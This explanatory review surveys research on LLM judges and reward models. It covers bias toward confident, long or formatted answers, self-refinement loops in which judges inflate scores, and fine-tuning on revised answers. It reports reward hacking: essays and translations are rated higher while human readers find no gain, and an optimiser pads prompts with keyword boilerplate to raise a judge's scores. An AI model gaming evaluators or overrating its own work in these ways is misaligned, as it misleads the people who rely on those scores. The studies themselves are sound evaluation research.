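correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

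All five reward models made the mistake of preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, because they often chose the direct wrong answer instead.

The newer Skywork reward model was tested in both this study and JudgeBiasBench, where an assertive tone flipped only 6% of its correct verdicts. Fein and colleagues used single-sentence responses, so the hedge took up much of the text, while JudgeBiasBench used full answers. The bullet-point test results also depended on text length, so a single number for a judge's bias towards confidence may not mean much.

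Penalising doubt makes some sense when a judge can't work out the answer, because confident writers may be right more often. But this rule rewards confidence whether or not the writer has grounds for it, and a reviser can make any answer sound more confident.

### Detail, depth and correctness

Judges respond to content as well as style. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues had 21 LLM judges choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs. The judges also compared each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness, specificity and level of detail. A statistical model that weighted these attributes predicted the judges' overall choices with about 82% accuracy.

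The judges often agreed on how responses differed but weighted those differences differently. When two judges disagreed about which response was better, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For two home-workout plans, all 19 judges in this analysis rated one as more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view rated the other as more insightful. Overall, eight judges preferred one plan and 11 preferred the other. Neither side was necessarily biased, since people can also disagree about which quality matters more.

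Some priorities are harder to defend, such as giving more weight to empathy than to correctness, as Gemma-3-27B did, or more to following instructions, as Gemma-4-31B did. But these weights are correlations, and the attributes overlap. Judges may have rated the response they preferred as more correct, like the teachers whose marks for content depended on spelling. When two judges disagreed overall, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. A halo effect could explain the lower agreement on accuracy, but so could facts that were difficult to judge.

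Among Cao and colleagues' datasets, the preferred response tended to be the more verbose one in Nectar and the less verbose one in PPE Best-of-K. A fixed preference for long or short answers would therefore help a judge on one dataset and hurt it on the other.

### Did the content stay the same?

A rewriting model may change an answer's content even when the prompt forbids it. If an expanded answer has a new explanation, or a simplified one has lost a qualification, the judge may have a good reason to change its verdict. *VoirDire* notes this problem with a widely reused set of rewrites, in which GPT-4 was supposed to add formatting or references but sometimes also rephrased or expanded the answer. The main studies dealt with it in different ways:

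| Study | Rewriting model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | GPT-4o | Human or automatic checks of correctness before restyling |
| JudgeBiasBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | A stronger model had to prefer the better answer after the rewrite |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Automatic limits on length |
| Ji and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Two people compared a sample of originals and rewrites |
| Fein and colleagues, length | Llama-3.1-8B | Correctness of the short solution |
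| Fein and colleagues, hedging | None | The same added phrase for every answer |

The fixed phrase gives the most control because nothing else in the answer changes. For a freer rewrite, the best check is to have people compare it with the original. Ji and colleagues' annotators judged that 93% of 320 sampled pairs had kept their scientific substance. For the version with the most hype, the figure was 87.5%, so about one in eight of those rewrites changed more than the style.

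RM-Bench's figures suggest that some of its rewrites lost content. GPT-4o was supposed to remove only the Markdown, but correct answers in the safety section shrank from an average of 385 tokens to 172, and formatting marks are unlikely to make up more than half of an answer. The short answers to general questions also contain much less than the detailed ones, at about 40 tokens compared with 351. A judge that prefers a full answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence may be responding to content as well as style.

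The Skywork model, however, did worst on maths and code, where the short versions kept 64% and 80% of the length of the detailed ones. Its difficulty in recognising errors is therefore a more likely cause of those results than lost content.

JudgeBiasBench keeps an altered pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agrees with the original human preference. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed this filter. It removes pairs in which the rewrite made the worse answer better, but also pairs in which style misled Gemini, so the remaining pairs may understate any bias that other judges share with Gemini. The filter also doesn't guarantee identical content, because an answer can lose a useful detail and still be the better one. The test of concrete detail changes content by design, because the rewriting model adds figures and technical terms to the worse answer.

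Li and colleagues' length limits can't reveal new content either. For a similar test on another benchmark, their prompt let GPT-4o add elaborations and examples as long as they only restated existing points. But elaborating on a false claim can make it more convincing, so some judges may have been persuaded by a better-developed error rather than by the extra length.

The choice of writer also affects the results. When Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new wrong answers to 200 of their questions, the judges' scores fell by an average of 17.8 points, although GPT-4o had rated the new errors as about as subtle as the originals. The judges' ranking stayed much the same on most measures. Such tests are therefore more reliable for comparing judges than for estimating how often a judge will make a mistake in a real pipeline.

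## What happens when answers are revised repeatedly on a judge's feedback

In a loop without training, such as Self-Refine, the model doesn't change, so if the judge's scores diverge from true quality, the cause must be the rewriting and judging. The judge's comments also shape the text it scores next, which doesn't happen when a judge chooses once between two versions.

### College essays edited over five rounds

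In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge. The judge marked each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall mark and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original.

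The researchers also varied whether the author and judge roles each saw one or three previous rounds of dialogue, which made four settings and 92 chains of essays per model.

As a hidden check, Pan and colleagues hired 23 readers, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three readers marked each version on the same rubric as the judge. No reader saw the judge's comments or more than one version from the same chain. A second copy of the judge also marked every version, without access to the dialogue or any influence on the rewriting.

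With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose and levelled off, while the readers' marks stopped rising and fell for the last version. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which both sets of marks kept rising. The copy of the judge that hadn't seen the dialogue gave marks close to the readers', so GPT-3.5 could assess these essays reasonably well without that context.

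One published chain of revisions shows how the judge's scores could rise. The essay being revised is about leading a school choral-speaking team, and the reviser and the judge both saw three earlier rounds.

| Version | Change from the previous version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First rewrite | Mostly synonyms and rearranged sentences | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
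| Second rewrite | New wording in the first paragraph, two sentences of reflection at the end | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Third rewrite | None | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge criticized the original essay for lacking vivid sensory description. The first rewrite replaced an image of a shadow enveloping the narrator with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment", yet the judge then praised the essay's vivid sensory descriptions and raised its mark for details by three points. The judge seems to have given credit for a correction it expected to find. The marks were also noisy. The third rewrite was identical to the second but scored two points lower for details.

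Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge made the same mistakes because they were the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the copy without the dialogue was the same model too. How much history each role saw also mattered. When both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's marks diverged from the readers', and they diverged further with three rounds than with one. When the roles saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even if the judge saw three rounds. With only 23 essays per setting, some of this pattern may be chance.

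GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its marks were higher than the readers' in the middle rounds, but the readers' marks were rising by the end. The experiment did not test having the model rewrite essays without a judge's comments, so repeated rewriting alone could have caused the decline with GPT-3.5.

### Models that overrate their own rewrites

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same gap in six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2, Mixtral and DeepSeek. Each model criticised and rewrote its own output for up to ten rounds, keeping a rewrite only if it scored the new version higher. The tasks were translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, writing a text that includes about 30 given words, and solving competition maths problems.

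They measured the gap with two statistics. If xᵢ is the model's score for output i minus the true score, then

bias = average of xᵢ

distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

The sums run over all pairs of outputs, including each output paired with itself. A positive bias means the model scores its own outputs too high on average. Skewness shows whether the errors lean to one side, which an average can hide. If a model scores three translations one point too low and a fourth three points too high, its bias is zero, but its skewness is 1 − 24/36, or 0.33. Skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when they all have the same nonzero value.

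Translations started at 0 and lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to −25. Xu and colleagues mostly estimated true quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference. They also had a graduate student mark 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after ten rounds:

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Skewness before | Skewness after |
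|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations. In one example, the Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both it and a human rater scored −11. Over two rewrites, "at this point" became "currently" and then "presently", and "he added" became "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but the translation still described rats instead of mice. The human rater again gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

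The rewritten translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to UniEval, another scoring program, but they were no more accurate. That is a poor result for a translation, because readers are less likely to notice a mistake in fluent text.

Xu and colleagues call the gap self-bias, but some of it would appear with any noisy judge, because selecting by score favours versions that the judge overrates. LLaMA2's bias rose from 8.8 to 20.9 when it picked the best of 32 of its own translations instead of producing just one, as expected if selection adds to the bias.

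A paraphrasing test gives better evidence that models prefer their own style, because it involved no selection. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrased 100 translations by a separate system. The paraphrases were less accurate than the originals, but the models did not lower their scores accordingly, so the bias of all three increased. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before paraphrasing them.

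### Feedback from a judge that can't see the requirements

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* includes the control that Pan and colleagues lacked, in which a model revises without any comments. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses to prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length or keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash then criticised the responses, with one judge seeing the prompt and the response and a "blind" judge seeing only the response. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama on factual questions, where the blind judge saw the question but not the background material, and on school maths, where the judge saw the solution but not the problem.

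The table gives the results after one revision. No judge took part in the final scoring.

| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions right | Maths solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Comments from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Comments from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

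On the first task, models that revised using the blind judge's comments fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When they were only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Revising with the comments therefore fixed no more requirements and broke nearly six times as many. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the broken requirements, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of edits to something else.

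In a subset of 300 responses, each round of revision with the blind judge lowered the share of requirements met, from 85% to 73% after the first round, 71% after the second and 68% after the third. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

In practice, judges rarely see only the response, so the researchers also tried one that saw the user's request with the specific requirements removed, as if they were in a developer's hidden instructions. Revising on its feedback still lowered the share by 8 points. The share also fell when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the blind judge.

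These losses differ from the inflated marks in the essay experiment because the revisions broke explicit requirements. A judge that doesn't know the requirements can still comment on how a response reads. If a user asked for a short answer entirely in lower case, advice to develop the point and fix the capitals sounds reasonable, but following it makes the answer wrong.

Rewriting can itself introduce errors. When told only to revise, Llama made 69 of 265 correct maths solutions wrong. The researchers argue that a model can reread an instruction to check a requirement but has nothing new to consult when checking a finished solution, so pressure to revise can lead it to change a correct answer. Gemini's comments on maths were unreliable even when it could see the problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informed judge, revision raised accuracy by about 6 points on maths and 16 on factual questions,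 so the judge's ability mattered as well as what it could see.

### Papers polished for a model reviewer

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which language models wrote, reviewed and revised papers, and was later updated with reviewers from 2026. In one test, a model rewrote 100 human-written machine-learning papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving their content. Once it had rewritten 40% of the text, the average review score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94 on a ten-point scale, where 6 meant acceptance. Clearer writing could account for some of the rise, since the test didn't compare the scores with human judgements of the rewritten papers.

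The model reviewers also preferred papers that a model had written from scratch. GPT-5.5 gave these an average of 5.77, compared with 5.44 for human papers on the same topics. Running the experiments would have cost too much, so the writing model predicted its results, with its reported gains capped at those of the matching human paper. The higher scores therefore can't reflect better experiments.

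Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science then compared 15 pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the model's in 33%. But Li and colleagues had chosen the 15 pairs in which the reviewer most favoured the model's paper. Pairs picked for an extreme score are likely to include the reviewer's largest mistakes, so people would probably have disagreed with it less across all 100 pairs.

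In later rounds, a model revised the low-scoring papers using the reviews, and their scores rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. Some increase would be likely even without revision, because review scores are noisy and a paper that scores low once will often score higher the next time.

The rise may overstate how much the papers improved. For 22 revised papers, Li and colleagues listed the complaints that had disappeared from the second review and had two people check whether the revision had dealt with them. Of the 230 complaints, 56 called for work that no rewriting could supply, such as comparisons with further methods. The revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174, or 47%. Nearly two thirds of the 230 complaints had therefore disappeared without a fix. The new text may have led the reviewer to drop them, or the reviewer may just raise different points each time it reviews a paper.

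Revision didn't raise every score. GPT-5.5 marked down papers about the risks or failures of AI models, and their scores stayed near 5 through five revisions, although human reviewers had scored some of them high enough for acceptance.

### Loops with newer models

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which used seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, as both writers and graders. Each writer found a dataset, wrote code to analyse it and reported the results in a short paper. A program ran the code and listed any failures. A grader then marked the project on 26 criteria, and the writer revised it twice using the marks, comments and list of failures.

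The average mark rose from 59% to 76%, but other measurements suggest that the graders' comments contributed only part of this gain. When other models marked the work, writers with feedback reached 78%, while writers with the same time to revise but no feedback reached 74%. (Both figures exclude Claude Haiku 4.5 as a writer.) Feedback made no clear difference to the share of projects whose code ran and produced a finished paper, a measure that doesn't depend on a grader's taste. That share rose from 73% to 79% with feedback and to 80% without.

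The averages don't show how much results differed between writers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 11 working projects to 20 out of 21, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 17 to 12. Opus 5.5 started with a high mark and gained only 3 points. Weaker graders generally didn't help stronger writers. Models still marked their own final projects about 9 points higher than other models did. Marks from the same grader for the same project varied by almost 4 points, so small changes between rounds mean little for a single project.

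Patent drafts also improved more when revised with a judge's feedback, at least by the judge's own scores. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol revise drafts for nine inventions, with or without reports from a separate judge. With little reasoning time, scores rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with the reports and to 6.33 without them. With more reasoning time, scores rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the reports and to 6.73 without them.

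A patent attorney who independently marked 22 drafts gave scores averaging 1.85 points lower than the judge's. The attorney's and judge's marks agreed well on the quality of the figures (correlation 0.83) but hardly at all on the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects (correlation 0.10). The low correlation may partly reflect a lack of variation, since the two marks for claims typically differed by only a third of a point. Even so, the judge's scores were not a useful guide to which draft had the stronger claims, and a revision loop that follows them could improve the drawings without strengthening the legal protection.

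Repeated revision can add words that the judge favours. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised a prompt instead of an answer. The optimiser detected that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so it rewrote the prompt to make every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. Scores rose although the explanations contained nothing new. The boilerplate resembles the memorised passages in coached GRE essays, but the optimiser produced it without coaching.

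A judge can also miss a real improvement. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a model rewrote answers with and without a comment from the actual user. When both rewrites came from the same two-stage procedure, an LLM judge preferred the ones made without the comment. Such a judge would steer a pipeline away from what the user had asked for.

### When revision helps

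Revision improved translations when the feedback identified real errors. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' self-criticism with reports from InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with a correct reference. The reports gave each error's location, type and severity, but not the correction. BLEURT scores for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini then rose steadily over five rounds. A human rater's score for GPT-4's sentence about diabetic rats rose from −11 to −1, and the final version included the four-month-old mice. BLEURT uses the same references as InstructScore, which may exaggerate the average gain, but the human score shows that GPT-4's translation of this sentence improved.

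Self-criticism can also work if the model can easily check its own output, and a missing word is much easier to find than a mistranslated one. On the task with 30 required words, GPT-3.5 used all of them in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% after five rounds of revision. The model still overestimated its progress and did not improve further.

Good feedback helps only if the model can use it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave models exact reports on whether their texts met a set of constraints, over eight rounds of revision. Average final success ranged from 17% for the weakest model to nearly 100% for the strongest. Models also tend to revise too readily when they have no new information. Tao and colleagues found that models changed their answers more often than people did. The models' changes made answers worse about as often as better, while a much larger share of people's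 changes were improvements.

When good writing is a large part of the goal, a judge's feedback may be useful even without a correct answer to compare against. In *LLM Review* (2026), small models wrote stories and revised them after reading one another's comments. Human ratings of the stories averaged about 4 out of 5, and the judge's scores were within 0.02 points of them on average, so the inflation that Pan and colleagues found is not inevitable.

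The strongest evidence from human readers in favour of such loops comes from a study of revising scientific papers. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first searched for a set of review criteria that predicted how often papers would be cited. A model then revised papers for up to 120 rounds to raise their scores on those criteria. It made local edits to the text and could not change the tables of results. For each of 364 papers, three machine-learning researchers compared the revision with the original without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the revision in 79% of pairs, and revisions received 74% of the individual votes.

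This loop differed from the essay experiment in ways that probably helped. Its criteria were based on citations, which reflect the behaviour of real readers but also depend on fashion and publicity, and the limits on editing protected most of the content. The revisions could improve only the presentation, which helps when a paper is hard to follow. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may have introduced subtle inaccuracies, and a reader comparing two versions for quality could easily miss them. The researchers also saw no papers that the model had revised without the criteria, so we can't tell from their votes how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from competent editing.

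## What models learn from fine-tuning on revised answers

Fine-tuning can train a judge's preferences into a model, where they remain after the judge and reviser are no longer used. Most experiments on this subject train models on separately written answers that a judge or a fixed rule has ranked. D'Oosterlinck et al. and Cayir et al. trained on revisions, so their results are the most directly relevant to revision pipelines. Bai, Kutasov and their colleagues at Anthropic also trained on revisions, but they mainly measured harmful or misaligned behaviour rather than the quality of ordinary answers.

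### What a preference pair teaches

If the rewrite in the boiling-water example corrects 80 °C to 90 °C and adds a heading, both changes enter the DPO loss in the same way, because the loss uses log-probabilities summed over an answer's tokens.

Suppose the model starts with a 95% chance of writing "80" and a 5% chance of writing "90", and training makes them equally likely. The gap between the two log-ratios grows by log(0.50/0.05) + log(0.95/0.50), or about 2.9. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56. If training instead leaves the chances of "80" and "90" unchanged and raises the chance of opening with a heading from 5% to 50%, the loss falls by the same amount.

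Learning the correct boiling point from one pair lowers the loss on very few others, but learning to add headings lowers it on every pair in which only the revision has them. Learning to check figures would also help on many pairs, but it is probably much harder.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single feature predicts the winner:

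accuracy = ½ + ½ |p(winner) − p(loser)|

Here p(winner) and p(loser) are the shares of winning and losing answers that have the feature, and a coin toss decides ties. If 80% of winning revisions and 20% of losing drafts have headings, a model could pick the winner 80% of the time from the headings alone. Curci and colleagues derive the formula for answers written independently, but it also holds for a draft and its revision, because only the difference between the two shares matters. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't make headings any less predictive of the winner.

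A small difference between the answers in a pair can have a large effect. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on answers with set numbers of bold section headings. The number of headings alone decided which answer in each pair won. The answers were not revisions, and no judge ranked them.

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
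| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The model that imitated answers with three sections moved towards writing three. The model trained with DPO to prefer three sections to two made nearly every word a heading, far beyond any example it had seen, because DPO had taught it to add headings but not when to stop. If a reviser adds just one heading to each draft, training with DPO on those revisions could therefore produce a model that adds many more.

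Models can also learn unwanted differences in substance. In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer answers sampled from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to those from one with 1.5 billion. Its average score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that it picked up a weakness of the larger Qwen model, which is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. The prompts may also have contributed, because training on other answers to nearly the same prompts lowered the score to 79.1.

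Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared how the answers in each training pair differ with how a model's answers change after training. They trained Llama-2-7B on its own sampled answers, ranked by a reward model. GPT-4o-mini then named the three most prominent differences in each of 200 training pairs, and did the same for 200 pairs of answers from before and after training. The two sets of differences were similar, both for relevant features such as truthfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone.

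Preference labels affect what a model learns even when the texts stay the same. Huang and Goyal also paired answers from two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. When a reward model picked the winner of each pair, training raised Llama-3.2-1B's win rate from 14.2% to 20.0% on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. When the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, was always labeled the winner, training lowered the win rate to 10.3%. The reward model had already chosen Gemma's answer in about 70% of pairs, so the gap between the two results came from changing the other 30% of the labels. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the model trained to prefer Gemma's answers did too.

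Many pairs may teach a model nothing about facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes training a model on new facts using pairs in which its own answer is the losing one. In about two thirds of these pairs, the losing answer already agreed with the correct one on the facts, so the model could learn only style from them. The paper proposes reversing the preference in those pairs and weighting them so that their effect on style cancels that of the others.

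### Minimal revisions compared with judged answers

CLAIR's minimal revisions are meant to reduce such accidental differences, but they still changed a lot of text when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32,000 prompts. The researchers measured the Levenshtein distance within each pair of answers, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. The distance averaged 1,108 for CLAIR pairs, only 12% less than for pairs in which a judge chose between two of the model's own answers.

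GPT-4 Turbo revised the drafts for CLAIR and was the judge for one of the comparison sets. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which Llama scored 41.45% before training. GPT-3.5 Turbo checked only whether answers matched the known ones. The table shows the largest gain in percentage points among 18 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

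| Source of the pairs | Levenshtein distance | DPO | APO-zero | Imitating winners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and its revision (CLAIR) | 1,108 | 0.55 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| Two of the model's own answers, ranked by a judge | 1,258 | 4.00 | 4.65 | 0.65 |
| Two other models' answers, ranked by a judge | 1,203 | 1.10 | 0.80 | −1.95 |
| Draft and GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | 2.45 |

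D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-zero, a training objective that raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, whereas DPO acts only on the gap between them. The advantage of revisions depended on the objective. With DPO, models trained on revisions did worse than models trained on either judge-ranked set.

Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints also inflates the results. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.9 points, while the best average gain for judge-ranked pairs, from a related objective, was 1.6. On a second version of the test with different questions, the averages were 4.4 and 3.5. The lead is about one point, much smaller than the peak of 7.65 suggests.

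The last row of the table gives the clearest evidence that revision itself matters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in both that row's dataset and CLAIR, but training on the answers it wrote from scratch lowered scores under both DPO and APO-zero. Keeping most of the draft seems to have focused the training on useful changes. The comparison with judge-ranked pairs is harder to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo supplied new text for CLAIR but only verdicts for the judged sets, so some of CLAIR's gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that a model can make similar gains by revising its own answers.

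The ranking changed when an LLM judge scored the results. On the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, training on the model's own judged answers raised the score by up to 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for CLAIR with APO-zero. One would expect this if judge-ranked pairs had taught the model some preferences that judges generally share. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran this test on only two checkpoints per training run, so chance may explain the difference.

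CLAIR didn't prevent length growth either. With APO-zero, answers became 520 characters longer on average, slightly more than the 484 for judge-ranked pairs with the same objective. Models that only imitated the revisions wrote 6,108 characters more, probably because some answers didn't end properly. The reviser's prompt didn't forbid extra length, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a future version could.

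### Rewrites accepted by a judge

Refine-n-Judge also trains on revisions, but without preference pairs. Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on the last rewrite that the judge had accepted for each prompt, and two others on the original answers. Four LLM judges then compared the models:

| Judge | Win rate of rewrites, 8B model | Win rate of rewrites, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
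| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

Llama 3.3-70B, which Cayir and colleagues name as both reviser and judge in their pipeline, gave the models trained on rewrites their highest win rate in each column of the table. Its figure was above the average of the other three judges by 6.7 points for the smaller model and 2.6 points for the larger one. This could reflect a preference for its own style, though the other judges also favoured the models trained on rewrites. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4 preferred these models in over 74% of comparisons, a higher figure than the table gives.

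Standard benchmarks gave similar results to the judges, but they also relied on LLM judging. On the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, training on rewrites instead of the original answers raised the smaller model's win rate from 34.8% to 37.5%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scores answers to 80 questions out of 10, the score rose from 6.9 to 7.5. The paper's summary gives the MT-Bench gain as 19%, which matches a comparison with the model before any fine-tuning. The gain over training on the original answers was about 9%.

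Cayir and colleagues checked the accuracy of some of the pipeline's own answers. When the task was to find the right acronym for a title, 81.2% of the refined answers were correct, compared with 74.8% of the answers the model gave in one attempt. Refinement also shortened answers by 52% when the researchers deliberately started from wordy ones. The pipeline can therefore correct errors and remove padding, but neither test involved a fine-tuned model. The trained models' win rates can't show whether they learned to be more accurate, better at presentation, or both.

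### Longer answers

In their 2024 self-rewarding experiments, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on sampled answers that it had ranked itself. Over two rounds of training, its average answer on AlpacaEval grew from about 1,100 characters to about 2,550. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10% to 20%, but that version of the test didn't adjust for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that longer answers may have contributed to the rise.

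An experiment by Geng and colleagues isolates the effect of a judge's labels more cleanly. They kept the same sampled answers from the two Qwen models but labelled them in two ways. In one dataset the larger model's answer always won, and in the other GPT-4o picked the winner. GPT-4o chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, so the datasets differed in only about a fifth of their labels. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the other labels did.

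The size rule may account for part of the 200-character difference, because its winning answers were on average shorter than its losing ones and may have taught brevity. GPT-4o's labels also affected more than length. The model trained on them scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), but lower on MATH, a competition maths test (40.6 against 42.6). Over 11 tests, the averages were 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size rule.

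*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a strong length bias in the data prepared for preference training of Olmo 3, an open language model. The data consisted of pairs of sampled answers, not revisions. Some pairs ranked a large Qwen model's answer above a small one's, and GPT-4.1 judged the others. The preferred answer was longer by at least 538 tokens in one fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and by at least 564 tokens in one fifth of the pairs ranked by model size, so a length bias can arise without a judge.

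They responded by filtering the pairs from ordinary chats and multi-turn conversations so that the winner and loser differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They left maths and code pairs unfiltered because longer working can help there. They also trained models with several other limits and compared performance with length before choosing the final one.

The filter made answers substantially shorter, but it also lowered scores on MATH and on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, so the longer answers must have included some useful working. In the developers' informal trials, almost everyone preferred the model that gave shorter answers. That result doesn't depend on the automated judge's preferences, though it is weaker evidence than a blind comparison would be.

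After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model trained on filtered pairs recovered its lost performance and overtook the one trained on unfiltered pairs. Its scores also rose more steadily. The developers suggest that a concise model makes better use of that stage's limit on tokens per answer. If so, a length filter may look harmful in tests run immediately after preference training but prove useful by the end of training.

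### Gains on tests with known answers

Preference training can also bring improvements that a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain. Training on the Qwen pairs labelled by model size raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score on MATH from 31.2 to 42.6 and on GSM8K, a test of school maths, from 76.0 to 83.4. Geng and colleagues report that the preferred answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so the training data favoured shorter answers on average.

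The original Tülu 3 dataset, in which GPT-4o ranked answers sampled from many models, produced similar gains, raising scores to 42.6 on MATH and 84.2 on GSM8K. Its preferred and rejected answers averaged 444 and 441 tokens, respectively. Judge-ranked data can therefore improve mathematical accuracy without favoring longer answers.

Presentation may still have helped. Reading through the Qwen pairs, Geng and colleagues found some in which the larger model wrote out its reasoning and the smaller one gave only an answer. This difference in style can also affect correctness, because writing out the reasoning can help a language model reach the right answer. In other pairs, the difference was just that only the larger model answered correctly.

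Curci and colleagues found a clearer advantage for judge-ranked data. They trained a small Olmo 2 model on sampled answers to a fixed set of prompts. In one dataset, an LLM judge had ranked answers from many models. In each of the others, the preferred answers all came from one model and the rejected answers from a smaller model in the same family. The table gives the change in score, and its last column is an average over these single-pair datasets.

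| Test | Many models, ranked by a judge | Larger model over smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that a program can check (IFEval) | +7.8 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.5 | +0.3 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | +6.3 | +0.5 |

The researchers attribute the failure of the single pairs to consistent differences between the two models' habits. In the Qwen pairs, the winner was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judge-ranked data. Two Olmo models had almost no length difference, so the researchers tested formatting instead. They used a simple classifier to distinguish winners from losers among answers to maths problems, based on 11 features such as bold type but not on the content. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random winner above a random loser, was 83% for an Olmo pair and 100% for another pair of models.

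During training, models distinguished winners from losers much more often in the single-pair data, yet their test scores hardly improved. This fits the idea that they were learning shortcuts, though Curci and colleagues didn't test whether removing the formatting differences restored performance. They also tried drawing answers from nine models without a judge. Average scores were higher than with the single pairs for three of the four models they trained, but still well below those with judge-ranked data.

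These results seem to conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that training on pairs labelled by model size worked as well as training on judge-ranked data. The studies used different prompts, trained models and sources of answers, and the preferred answers in Geng's pairs were not usually the longer ones. Labelling by size may work when the larger model's advantage in quality is more consistent than its differences in style.

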